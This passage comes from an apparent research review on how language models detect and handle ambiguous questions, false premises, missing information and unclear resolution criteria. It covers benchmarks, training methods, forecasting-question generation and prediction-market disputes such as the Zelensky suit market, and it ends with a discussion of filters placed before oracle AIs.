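Su and Cardie attribute the models' tendency to answer without asking to their training. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of responses, and if raters prefer a complete answer to a question, the model learns not to ask. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest more specifically that raters can't tell whether a clarifying question would have led to a better answer, because they usually compare single responses and don't see how the conversation continues.

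Both explanations are plausible, but neither study measures the effect. Su and Cardie only observe how finished models behave. Zhang, Knox and Choi used a reward model, a program trained to predict which of several responses is better, to rank clarifying questions against each other. The model had been trained on millions of comparisons made by GPT-4 rather than by people, and it was poor at identifying the useful questions. This shows that it judged clarifying questions badly, but not that it preferred direct answers. A more direct test would give a reward model trained on people's ratings a good clarifying question and a direct answer to the same ambiguous question, and count how often it prefers the answer.

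The task itself could also explain these results. Su and Cardie write that each model "is asked to answer it directly", and a model that follows such an instruction won't ask anything. In an additional run, which their appendix labels as telling models to refuse if a question was ambiguous, most of the OpenAI models stayed within a few points of their original accuracy. This suggests that they rarely refused, although the appendix doesn't give refusal rates for that run.

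A second explanation is that models can often answer only one reading of an ambiguous question. GPT-4.1 answered every disambiguated rewrite correctly for 21% of the questions. If a model has learned only one release date for the Harry Potter film, asking which release the user meant has little benefit.

There is also some evidence that the habit of answering without asking doesn't depend on ratings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, gave three open models a prompt that only asked for an answer. None of the models produced a recognisable request for clarification to an ambiguous question on any of the five test sets. They describe these models as not having undergone alignment training. If that includes training on ratings, a model can fail to ask without having learned from raters that it shouldn't. But the phrase may refer only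 to their own training method, and they detected requests by searching for words such as "ambiguous" and "clarify", which would have missed a response like "Which film do you mean?"

### Search agents that can ask

A wrong assumption does more harm when other steps depend on it. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark that tests this with search agents, which are language models that look things up on the web over many steps. It has 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, and each is a chain of smaller questions, where one answer feeds into the next question.

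The researchers started from chains with one correct path and made some of the steps ambiguous. For instance, a step that identified a film by its director and year might keep only the director, so several films fit. They added 463 such points, one to three per task. In 38% of them, a description fits several people or things; in 24%, it fits several versions or dates; and in 11%, the standard for a ranking is missing. The remaining 27% contain a factual error, which is a false premise rather than an ambiguity.

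At each step the agent can search, ask the user or answer. If it asks a relevant question, a simulated user run by Gemini 3 Flash supplies a clue that the researchers wrote in advance. Eleven models took part, all released in the previous six months according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*. Each model did the tasks once without any mention of ambiguity and once with a hint to watch for it and ask when necessary. GPT-5.4's usage filters blocked so many tasks that Tao and colleagues left it out of the comparison. The last row of the table averages the other ten.

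| Model | Correct, no hint | Correct, hint | Detection F1, no hint | Detection F1, hint | Questions per task, no hint | Questions per task, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 64.5% | 75.6% | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% | 68.9% | 0.58 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 14.6% | 16.0% | 51.8% | 0.07 | 0.42 |
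| Ten-model average | 28.6% | 33.7% | 45.3% | 64.9% | 0.55 | 1.05 |

These models ask far more often than those in Su and Cardie's study. They are newer, but they also have an explicit option to ask, so the difference may come from the setting. The average model still asked roughly one question for every two tasks, although a task contains 2.2 ambiguous points on average. Some agents may have made a mistake before reaching the later ambiguous points.

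The hint nearly doubled the number of questions the models asked and raised detection F1 by about 20 points, but the share of correct final answers rose by only five points. Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax-M2.7 got slightly fewer answers right with the hint. Ambiguity still accounted for much of the difficulty. When Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguous points from the tasks and tested five of the models, accuracy was 27 to 40 points higher than on the ambiguous tasks without a hint, reaching 81% for Gemini.

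Unnecessary questions and missed ambiguities both lower detection F1, and the main results don't report them separately. With the hint, detection accuracy, which also reflects both errors, rose for all ten models, so the ambiguities they newly caught outnumbered any additional unnecessary questions.

Tao and colleagues also compared agents that asked with agents that guessed. On 146 ambiguous points, agents that searched and then asked got past the point 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed immediately and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. If success at each point were independent, an agent would get through three points 81% of the time by searching and then asking, and 18% of the time by guessing immediately.

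The benefit of asking is probably smaller in real use, because this simulated user always has a clue that settles the ambiguity. Tao and colleagues attribute the poor results of repeated searching to agents that notice their uncertainty but don't ask about it. But agents may search longer at points that are harder to guess, in which case that difficulty would explain both the longer searches and the poor results.

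Asking well and asking often are also different skills. Without a hint, Qwen3.6-Max had the highest share of well-aimed questions, at 94.7%, but it asked so rarely that this figure is based on fewer than about 20 questions. MiniMax-M2.7 asked about nine times as often, but only 61% of its questions led to progress.

### Letting a model read its own answers

A model that can only ask or answer has no good response when a question is clear but the model doesn't have the answer. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) adds a third option, declining to answer. Its method, belief-augmented generation, samples several responses to a question from a model, gives them back to the same model as text, and has it reason about them before choosing among the three options.

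A model that reads the answers could separate cases that an entropy score confuses. If the answers are "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta", it could recognise two places called Georgia and ask which one the user means. If they are 1871 and 1872 for someone's birth year, it could recognise two guesses about the same fact and abstain.

The six models in the experiments rarely asked for clarification or abstained by default. Belief-augmented generation improved their answers and made their choices about whether to answer, ask or abstain match their measured uncertainty more closely. Like the detectors that compare answers, it can't help when every sample reflects the same reading of the question.

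### Training on the ambiguity a model perceives

Prompting changes a model's behavior for one conversation, while training can change its default. It is hard to choose a training signal (the measure that marks one response as better than another) that teaches the model to ask clarifying questions when it should, but not all the time.

Kim and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Tree of Clarifications) argue that a model should ask only about ambiguity it can perceive. If it has no information about a second reading, the question is effectively clear to it. Their method, alignment with perceived ambiguity, has four stages. The model first answers labelled questions from AmbigQA, and the researchers set aside those it gets wrong, including ambiguous questions that it answered directly. The model then rewrites each of these to be more specific. It might add "during the American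 Revolution" to a question about who commanded the British forces in Boston. The training signal is the information gain

gain = H(question) − H(rewrite),

where H is the model's average uncertainty about each successive word of the text. A question with a gain above 0.1 counts as ambiguous, whatever the human label. In the third stage the model writes a request for clarification, or the researchers use a stock phrase. Last, they fine-tune the model on equal numbers of these requests and of questions that it had answered correctly.

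The formula measures how predictable the wording is, not how much the answers vary. Suppose a question has eight words with an average uncertainty of 4 bits, and the rewrite adds four words with an average of 1 bit. The new average is (32 + 4)/12 = 3 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. Any predictable addition produces a gain, even if it doesn't resolve any ambiguity. Still, the gain seems to carry some information about ambiguity, because models trained on high-gain questions did one to two points better than models trained on randomly chosen ambiguous ones, and those trained on low-gain questions did worse.

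For Llama 2 7B with stock phrases, the method achieved an F1 of 75.5% on the ambiguous class in AmbigTriviaQA, where half the questions are ambiguous. Training on all 10,036 labelled questions gave 71.3%, and always asking for clarification would give 66.7%. On SituatedQA questions whose answers depend on the date, the method achieved 39.6%, barely above the 38.5% for always asking.

Kim and colleagues measure needless requests for clarification by taking the clear questions a model answered correctly before training and counting how many prompt such a request after training. Their method had the lowest rate of all the trained models, but they show the rates only in a chart. The published F1 scores are compatible with a wide range of rates. On AmbigTriviaQA, the scores for the two classes are consistent with no needless requests and a recall of 61%, but also with needless requests on about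 half of the clear questions and a recall of about 91%.

### Training on the choice between asking and answering

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a model on pairs of responses, one asking for clarification and the other answering. The preferred response is the one that asks when the question is ambiguous and the one that answers when it is clear. Their method, action-based contrastive self-training, builds on direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair and lowers that of the other.

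The preference pairs change during training. The model being trained writes its own response, and a classifier checks whether it asked or answered. If that was the wrong choice, the response becomes the rejected one. If it was the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers. The whole exchange becomes the preferred response if the answer is good enough and the rejected one if it isn't. The model therefore has to ask at the right time and use the reply.

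Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on 50 to 250 conversations. They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference responses. They report accuracy and two averages of the F1 scores for asking and answering, one weighted by class size and one unweighted. These three scores are enough to estimate how often each model made each kind of mistake. The estimates in this table are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

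| Data | Conversations | Method | Ambiguous, model answered | Clear, model asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC (financial reports) | 50 | Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 3% |
| PACIFIC (financial reports) | 50 | Contrastive self-training | 43% | 2% |
| PACIFIC (financial reports) | 250 | Supervised fine-tuning | 25% | 3.5% |
| PACIFIC (financial reports) | 250 | Contrastive self-training | 25% | 1.5% |
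| Abg-CoQA (text passages) | 250 | Supervised fine-tuning | 52% | 43% |
| Abg-CoQA (text passages) | 250 | Contrastive self-training | 90% | 4% |

On PACIFIC, the method caught more ambiguous questions when trained on few conversations. With 250 conversations, its advantage was that it asked fewer needless questions. Answers also improved after clarification, from an F1 of 43.5% to 57.2% with 50 conversations and from 56.7% to 62.0% with 250. The missing detail in these questions is often a year, as when a question asks for a company's total liabilities and the table has columns for 2018 and 2019. This makes it fairly easy to learn when to ask.

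On Abg-CoQA, the model avoided needless questions mainly because it rarely asked any. It answered better than the other trained models but missed about nine out of ten ambiguous questions. Annotators rarely agreed on this dataset's labels, and Chen and colleagues warn that training on noisy labels can lead a model to ask unnecessary questions. This may have happened to the supervised model, which asked for clarification on about 43% of the clear questions.

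Their third test set, AmbigSQL, contains clear database requests and versions that the researchers made ambiguous. After 250 conversations, both methods chose correctly whether to ask or answer at least 99.8% of the time. Half of the requests are clear, so neither model asked needlessly about more than 0.4% of the clear ones. These scores suggest the alterations were easy to spot, and they are weak evidence of how the models would handle requests that people leave incomplete by accident.

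### Scoring a reply by how the conversation ends

Zhang, Knox and Choi base their training signal on whether users end up with the answer they wanted. For each question, they simulate several users, one for each answer that annotators found. A direct answer's score is the share of users who wanted that answer. For a clarifying question, each simulated user replies, the model answers, and the score is the share of users who receive the answer they wanted. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tie, the direct answer is preferred.

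For example, suppose one user wants the date of the Harry Potter film's premiere and another wants the date of its cinema release. Answering "16 November" satisfies only the second user and scores 0.5. Asking which date they mean scores 1 if the model then gives both dates correctly, so the model learns to ask. If it gives only the cinema date correctly, asking also scores 0.5, and ties are resolved in favour of the direct answer. The training signal therefore depends on what the model can answer as well as on whether the question is ambiguous.

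The researchers trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma models with seven or eight billion parameters. Models that always asked a clarifying question reached an average F1 of 32.8% to 36.5% on the final answers, four to six points higher than with rankings from the reward model. Models that answered directly scored 21% to 25%.

Some of the gain from asking before answering may come from how the tests simulated the user. Always asking raised Llama 2's F1 over direct answers by 11 points on ambiguous questions and by 13 points on clear ones, where the user has nothing to clarify and the reply shouldn't help that much. GPT-4 played the user and had the correct answer in its prompt. Zhang, Knox and Choi discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the answer without stating it. They interpret the gain on clear questions as evidence that clarification can help a model recover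 the right answer more generally.

Another version of the model could choose whether to ask. With Llama 2, it asked about 56% of the questions and had an F1 of 24.3%, compared with 21.1% for always answering directly and 32.8% for always asking. Its choices matched the human labels 53.7% of the time. Choosing at random at the same rate would have matched them 52.1% of the time, and always asking 60%. These figures imply that the model asked about roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the clear ones. The method improved the clarifying questions and their use, but did little to help the model tell when a question needed clarifying.

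The model was better at recognising when it could safely answer directly, which is closer to what the training rewarded. Zhang, Knox and Choi also scored its choices between asking and answering over all the questions, counting a direct answer as the right choice only when the question was clear and the model's answer was correct. By that standard, 61.9% of its choices were right, compared with 55.4% for random choices. It may be reasonable for a model to ask about a clear question if its answer would be wrong, but the user would still find the request puzzling.

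### When asking is the wrong choice

The cost of a needless question depends on how much it would annoy the user and how often the obvious reading is the one they meant. Suppose a model can answer every reading correctly, and let p be the probability that the user means the reading it would choose. Asking raises the chance of a right answer from p to 1. If an extra exchange costs a fraction c of the value of a right answer, asking is worthwhile only when

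1 − p > c.

If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.2, the value Kuhn and colleagues used for needless questions, the model should ask only if fewer than 80% of users mean the obvious reading.

Detection errors make the condition stricter. If only a share q of the questions a model flags are really ambiguous, asking about all of them is worthwhile on average when q(1 − p) > c. In Su and Cardie's test without passages, 64% of the questions that GPT-4o judged ambiguous had that label, so with c = 0.2, p would have to be below 69%. GPT-4o also answered only 55% of the disambiguated rewrites correctly, so it would often give a wrong answer even after the user clarified the question. If that figure applies to the less obvious readings, the condition becomes 0.64 × 0.55 × (1 − p) > 0.2, which requires p below 43%. A direct answer is then better for factual questions with one dominant reading,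 especially if the model states the reading it assumed.

Asking is more worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences. In the example of the dog owner who doesn't mention the animal's weight, a wrong guess could be harmful, and the user can easily supply the number. In a long search task, one wrong assumption can waste every later step. In these cases, c is small compared with the value of getting the answer right.

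Sometimes another response is better than guessing or asking. A search agent should first look for information that resolves the ambiguity, since the user shouldn't have to do research that the agent can do. When a question has two or three readings with short answers, the model can answer each one. When the answer is unknown, or the model doesn't have it, the model should say that, because no reply from the user will help.

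A clarifying question also needs someone to answer it. A counterfactual oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its output, so a clarifying question would go unanswered in those cases. The person using it therefore has to resolve any ambiguity before submitting the question.

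## False premises, missing data and unclear resolution criteria

A question can have a single reading and still have no answer, or no way to tell which answer is right. In *Reverse Question Answering* (2024), language models receive an answer and write a question to fit it. One of the resulting questions was "How old was the world's oldest tortoise, Jonathan, when he passed away in 2022?", but Jonathan was still alive when the study appeared. The researchers read 30 questions from each model. Some had a false premise, like this one, while others omitted information, had no agreed answer, or asked about something nobody has discovered yet. Omissions and false premises were the most common faults.

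A detector that looks for several readings should not flag the tortoise question. One that compares answers might flag it because the invented ages vary, but asking what the user meant cannot correct a false premise.

### False premises

The title question of *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) wrongly assumes that a linguist invented it. The paper attributes about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, to assumptions that the available evidence did not support. It proposes a program that writes out a question's assumptions, checks each one, and explains any that fail. In a user study, people preferred such explanations to the replies that existing systems would ideally give.

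*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found false premises in 25% of questions from an online forum where people ask for simple explanations. The programs it tested were moderately good at identifying what a question assumed but struggled to tell whether the assumption was true, largely because they had trouble finding the right evidence. Another test set from this period, (QA)², uses search queries. According to *PreWoMe* (2023), it has 570 evaluation questions, half with a false premise. That balance is convenient for testing but unlike the mix of questions people ask.

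Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) examined the effect of this imbalance in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They ran many published methods on four test sets, including CREPE and (QA)², and scored each response from 1 to 5. A response to a question with a false premise scored 5 if it identified the error and justified the correction. A response to a question with true premises scored 5 if it didn't try to correct anything. In almost every setting, methods that scored higher on questions with false premises scored lower on questions with true ones.

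To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave models the correct list of premises and tested only the fact-checking step. The table shows some results for Syn-QA², whose questions come from a database of facts with some names swapped, and Cancer-Myth, whose questions are about cancer.

| Model and evidence | Syn-QA², false premises rejected | Syn-QA², true premises accepted | Cancer-Myth, false premises rejected | Cancer-Myth, true premises accepted |
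|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 93.7% | 76.3% | 96.0% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all passages | 95.0% | 66.0% | 98.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all passages, with reasoning | 96.7% | 51.0% | 96.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 95.0% | 44.3% | 94.0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all passages | 97.3% | 9.3% | 100% | 6.9% |

The false-premise scores are nearly perfect because the models reject almost everything they can't confirm. Qwen2.5-7B accepted fewer than one true premise in ten. Giving Gemini time to reason about the passages made it reject more true premises. Questions often have several premises, which makes the problem worse. If a checker accepts each true premise 76% of the time and its errors are independent, it accepts a question with two true premises only 58% of the time.

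Wang and colleagues also labelled 100 questions that people had put to chatbots, and about 13 had a false premise. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 21%. They used the 13% to weight the two scores:

expected score = 0.13 × (score on false premises) + 0.87 × (score on true premises).

A method that gains one point on false premises is therefore worse overall if it loses more than 0.15 points on true ones. By this measure, answering without checking for false premises was the best method. The weighting treats both errors as equally harmful, which is doubtful for medical questions, where repeating a myth can do more harm than wrongly correcting a true premise. Wang and colleagues also expect false premises to be more common in medicine and law. They did not test the largest models of 2026, which may be better at confirming true premises.

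### Missing quantities

The question "A cinema ticket costs £8. How much change does a family get from £50?" cannot be answered without the number of tickets, n, because the change in pounds is 50 − 8n. *QuestBench* (2025) tests whether a language model can identify what is missing. It treats a problem as a set of variables linked by rules, with one necessary value left out, and the model picks the question that would supply it from a list. In the cinema example, the correct choice is to ask how many tickets the family bought, not which film they saw.

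The benchmark has four kinds of task. Two are school maths problems, one written in words and the other as equations. The logic tasks leave out whether one statement is true, and the planning tasks leave out part of the starting situation. The table shows how often models from 2024 and early 2025 picked the right question without worked examples.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths, equations | Maths, words |
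|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |

These models easily found what was missing from short maths problems. The logic and planning tasks require working backwards from the goal through many rules to find the one unknown that matters, and even the best model failed at least half the time. Because the tasks were built with information missing, the scores are not a good measure of how often a model would ask for a value when nothing is missing.

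Choosing from a list is also easier than noticing missing information unprompted. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) compares reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with models that answer at once. When a problem lacked a necessary premise, the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as they did for well-defined problems, and the extra text didn't help them identify what was missing. They often noticed the problem early, then kept returning to the question and guessing what the user had meant. The other models gave shorter responses and were quicker to point out the missing premise.

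This resembles Su and Cardie's finding that models may judge a question ambiguous without asking about it. A designer might therefore learn more from a model's chain of thought than from its final answer. For problems that translate into equations, a better check is to have a program solve for the unknown and reject the question if the solution still contains another variable, as 50 − 8n does.

### What resolution criteria must state

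A question about the future may have true premises and all the necessary quantities, but its answer does not exist yet. It therefore needs resolution criteria, the written rules that determine which evidence, by which date, settles it. Forecasting websites depend on these criteria. One such site, Metaculus, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050.

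Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a system in which language models write forecasting questions. Their instructions to the models include a loose question, whether Putin and Zelensky will meet before 2026, and explain that "meet" needs a definition. The table completes this question with invented rules.

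| Element | What the loose question leaves open | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Whether a phone call or a meeting of envoys counts | Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky are in the same room and speak to each other, directly or through interpreters |
| Threshold | Whether a handshake is enough | The conversation lasts at least ten minutes |
| Source | Who decides whether it happened | At least two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse report it |
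| Deadline | When the period starts, and in which time zone it ends | The conversation begins between 00:00 UTC on 15 October 2025 and 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2025, and the reports appear by 7 January 2026 |
| Edge cases | What to do if reports are incomplete | Video calls don't count. If no report gives the length, a meeting that the agencies call "talks" counts. In all other cases the answer is no |

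The start date matters because the two presidents met in Paris in December 2019, so the answer to the loose question was already yes. The second date in the deadline row allows for a meeting on 30 December that becomes public a few days later. Bosse and colleagues also require a source that is certain to exist when the question is resolved. A monthly government statistic qualifies, but "a report by a consultancy" doesn't, because the consultancy may never publish that figure.

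The rules still leave some ambiguity, since one agency could report a conversation of "about ten minutes" and another a "brief exchange". Bosse and colleagues' practical test is whether ten people who read the question and the source would broadly agree on the outcome.

Making a question stricter can also change what it is about. For a question about war between China and Taiwan, Bosse and colleagues suggest asking whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" is easier to define than "war", but a naval blockade alone would then count as a no. In their instructions, faithfulness to the original question is desirable but less important than the quality of the new one. That is sensible for a forecasting tournament, where any good question is acceptable, but someone consulting an oracle AI could get an accurate answer to a question they didn't want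 to ask.

### How question-writing programs check their own questions

Bosse and colleagues' system uses a language model with web access to propose up to seven rough questions about each of 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. This produced 14,073 questions, and a second model added background and resolution criteria to each. Four checkers, also language models with web access, then examined the results.

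One checker judged whether research and good judgement would help answer the question. Another rated its clarity, checking that it defined its key terms, that dates had a year and a time zone, that thresholds distinguished "at least 50%" from "more than 50%", and that no technicality could produce an answer against the spirit of the question. A third opened the named source to see whether it existed and contained the required figure. A fourth made a forecast to identify questions with an obvious answer, but Bosse and colleagues kept those because there were few. They kept only questions that received the top rating from each of the first three checkers.

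After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, or 11%. The published figures don't show how many of the others were rejected for being unclear, because dull questions and duplicates were also removed.

Expert forecasters then read 149 of the surviving questions and accepted 112 (the paper prints 122, but only 112 fits its percentages and total). They rejected 25 as trivial or uninteresting and 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Separately, an expert determined the correct outcomes of 100 randomly chosen questions after their deadlines had passed and judged that three should be annulled, meaning that no answer could stand. From this result, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

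They compare this with about 8% for the human-written questions on Metaculus and conclude that the system matches or exceeds human quality. The evidence supports "matches" better, because 8% is inside the interval. The comparison is also uneven, because the system's questions all had to resolve within eleven weeks, while Metaculus hosts questions that stay open for years, which leaves more time for problems to arise.

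Models were much worse at recognising a failed question afterwards. Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro resolved the 1,499 questions, with Claude Opus 4.5 added when they disagreed. This process annulled five questions, although an annulment rate of 3% would imply about 45. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues observed that these agents accepted snippets from search results without checking whether the source was admissible.

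Even a precise question can be hard to settle when the answer is no. One example is whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names under particular executive orders between two dates. The Gemini agents got this question wrong because they found no news of such additions and took that as evidence that there were none. A lack of news is good evidence that the US has not attacked Greenland, because an attack would be widely reported, but it is not good evidence that an office has left a list unchanged.

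*CruxBench* (2026) tells models to mark a question as unresolvable if the criteria are unclear, the evidence is indirect, reports conflict, or the model is otherwise uncertain. This should reduce wrong answers, but a test that drops all such questions will contain only those whose outcomes happened to be clear.

Tests built from past events can also give away an answer when only one outcome could have been settled by the test date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Only "no" could have been settled by 2025, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. If a model has the test date, it can deduce the answer without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had resolved early in this way, and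 that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. They recommend using only questions for which every possible outcome could be verified at the time of the test.

They also examined questions that models wrote from news reports after the event. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this without having read the news, but it would pass checks for clear criteria because it specifies an exact event, place and date. A high score on such checks therefore doesn't make a question a fair test.

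### How often people annul or dispute questions

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes how bets are settled on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Each market has a written rule that defines the event and often names the sources used to settle it. When the outcome is known, someone proposes an answer to UMA's "optimistic oracle", a blockchain service. If anyone disputes the proposal during a set period, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the answer.

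Estimates of how often this happens vary. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, estimates that about 1.5% of UMA proposals are disputed. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, collected Polymarket's records up to October 2025. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, counted events on the blockchain up to September 2026.

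| Study | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | Annulled questions on Metaculus | About 8% |
| Kota | Disputed proposals on UMA | About 1.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | Polymarket events with a dispute | 0.4% (558 of 140,582) |
| Jia and colleagues | Disputes per proposal on Polymarket | 0.2% (4,334 of 2,123,464) |

The low Polymarket figures partly reflect what people bet on. Sports and cryptocurrency prices are by far the largest categories, and a final score or a price at a given hour seldom leaves room for argument. Disputes and annulments also measure different things. A disputed market still ends with an answer, and the dispute may only correct a carelessly proposed one. An unclear market isn't counted if nobody finds it worthwhile to challenge. None of these rates directly measures how many questions were badly posed.

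### The suit

On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Zelensky, who usually wore military-style clothes, would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. Wen and colleagues recount that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie and the pieces did not match.

According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market first resolved to yes on 1 July, and a dispute followed. The challengers proposed no, and Bankless reported that other traders then challenged that proposal. 404 Media reported that more than $160 million was at stake hours before the final decision. In the vote, 93.25% went to "No Suit" and 5.44% to yes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, and the market closed as no on 8 July. Some losing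 traders accused large token holders of manipulating the vote, which UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied.

"Suit" is vague rather than ambiguous, and the outfit was a borderline case. The losing side argued that the outcome was supposed to follow a consensus of credible reporting, and that many reputable outlets had called the outfit a suit. But a journalist who writes "suit" in passing isn't deciding exactly what counts as one, so the reports could not settle whether the outfit qualified.

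This fault was visible in advance, because an earlier market on the same question had resolved to no in May, after Zelensky wore a similar outfit. A checker that tested whether the rules defined every key term should have flagged "suit", and defining it as a jacket and trousers cut from the same cloth would have removed most of the doubt. Craig, writing for DL News, lists other disputes over single words. In January 2025, traders lost a $120 million bet that the US would not ban TikTok before May. A law banning the app took effect that month, but the government did not enforce it, so the outcome depended on what "banned" meant.

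### Can a model predict disputes from the rules?

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which Polymarket events would be disputed. They paired 549 disputed events with 549 undisputed ones and gave four models only the rules and dates, along with twelve worked examples. Random guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1 54%, Qwen-Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%.

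Wen and colleagues conclude that the wording of the rules is only a weak guide, and that disputes arise mainly from later developments such as conflicting reports and delayed confirmation. The experiment doesn't measure those developments, so this explanation is a plausible guess. The rules also seem to carry more information than the models used. GPT-4o flagged about 26% of the disputed events and 46% of the undisputed ones, so reversing its labels would have given 60% accuracy, higher than Claude's. Perhaps it flagged loosely worded markets that few people cared about, while disputes concentrate in markets with enough money at stake to justify a challenge. Predicting disputes is therefore a poor test of whether models recognise unclear criteria.

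Models did much better once a dispute had begun and they could search the web. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with UMA's final decision in 232 of 259 cases (90%). The models were told to use only information from before the vote, but Paleka and colleagues show that even search engines' date filters let later information through. Some of the agreement may therefore come from pages that reported the result.

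Kota had three models settle 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, using the same search results. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and those answers matched Kalshi's decision 97.9% of the time. The best combined vote was right on 83.4% of all questions, which implies only about 70% on the rest. Disagreement between models is therefore useful for flagging questions for human review, but only after the event.

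### Faults that appear only after the event

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a Polymarket market on the winner of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship. The market allowed only one winner, but Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title. Before the final, "Who will win?" would have seemed clear to almost anyone. Similarly, one of the three failed questions in Bosse and colleagues' audit relied on official US data, and a government shutdown stopped the collection.

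Resolution criteria sort possible outcomes into those that make the answer yes, those that make it no, and those that leave it undecided. A checker can test the criteria only against outcomes it generates. If a gap in the criteria leaves some outcomes undecided but none of them occurs, the gap may go unnoticed. Suppose 20% of questions have such a gap and the actual outcome falls into it 15% of the time. Then 3% of all questions will need annulment, and the other 17% with gaps will look sound. This could explain why expert readers in Bosse and colleagues' study rejected 8% of questions as flawed while only 3% failed in practice, though the samples are too small to be sure.

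A question writer can close many gaps without foreseeing them by adding a default answer. Polymarket's rule for whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election says that the market "will resolve to 'No'" otherwise. A default settles the outcomes that nobody thought of, but it can't settle whether a borderline case meets the condition. The suit market would have had the same dispute with or without a default, because the traders disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit. A default can also give a misleading answer. If the chess rules had said that a shared title counts for neither player, the answer to whether Carlsen would be champion would have been no.

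The alternative is to annul the question when something unforeseen happens, which changes the best answer for an oracle AI to give. Suppose the oracle is scored by Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule, −(F − o)², if the question stands and gets zero if it is annulled. Its best answer is then the average of F over the outcomes in which the question stands. If a shutdown would annul a question about the unemployment figure, the oracle's answer is a forecast that assumes no shutdown, and the asker would have to read it that way even if a shutdown is more likely than not.

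## Using a detector as a filter before an oracle

A filter could in principle catch ambiguous wording or a missing date before a question reaches an oracle AI, because these faults are present when the question is written. Some other gaps in the resolution criteria become apparent only when the event happens.

An asker submits a written question with its resolution criteria. A detector then returns a label, a score or a list of possible readings. Based on that result, the filter admits the question, rejects it, asks what the asker meant, or rewrites the question and waits for the asker to confirm the new version. A reply or a rewrite produces new text, which goes back to the detector. Only admitted text reaches the oracle, and the scorer has to use exactly the same text, because a later edit could introduce a second reading.

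*AmbiSQL* (2025) describes a system that runs this kind of loop on database questions. It looks for ambiguous phrases, shows the user which parts of the database each phrase might refer to, and asks a multiple-choice question, which the user can skip if it is irrelevant. Users can also add their own conditions. The system then rewrites the user's question to include them and checks it again, since the new conditions may be ambiguous too.

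A search of arXiv found no paper that proposes or tests an ambiguity filter in front of an oracle AI, though someone may have suggested one on a blog or forum. Writers on oracles restrict the questions for a different reason. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an oracle whose answers people always read, and recommends questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. "Will this share rise?" may not qualify, because investors who read "yes" may buy the share and push it up. An ambiguity detector isn't designed to catch this problem, so the oracle's operators would need a separate check for it.

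### How many ambiguous questions get through

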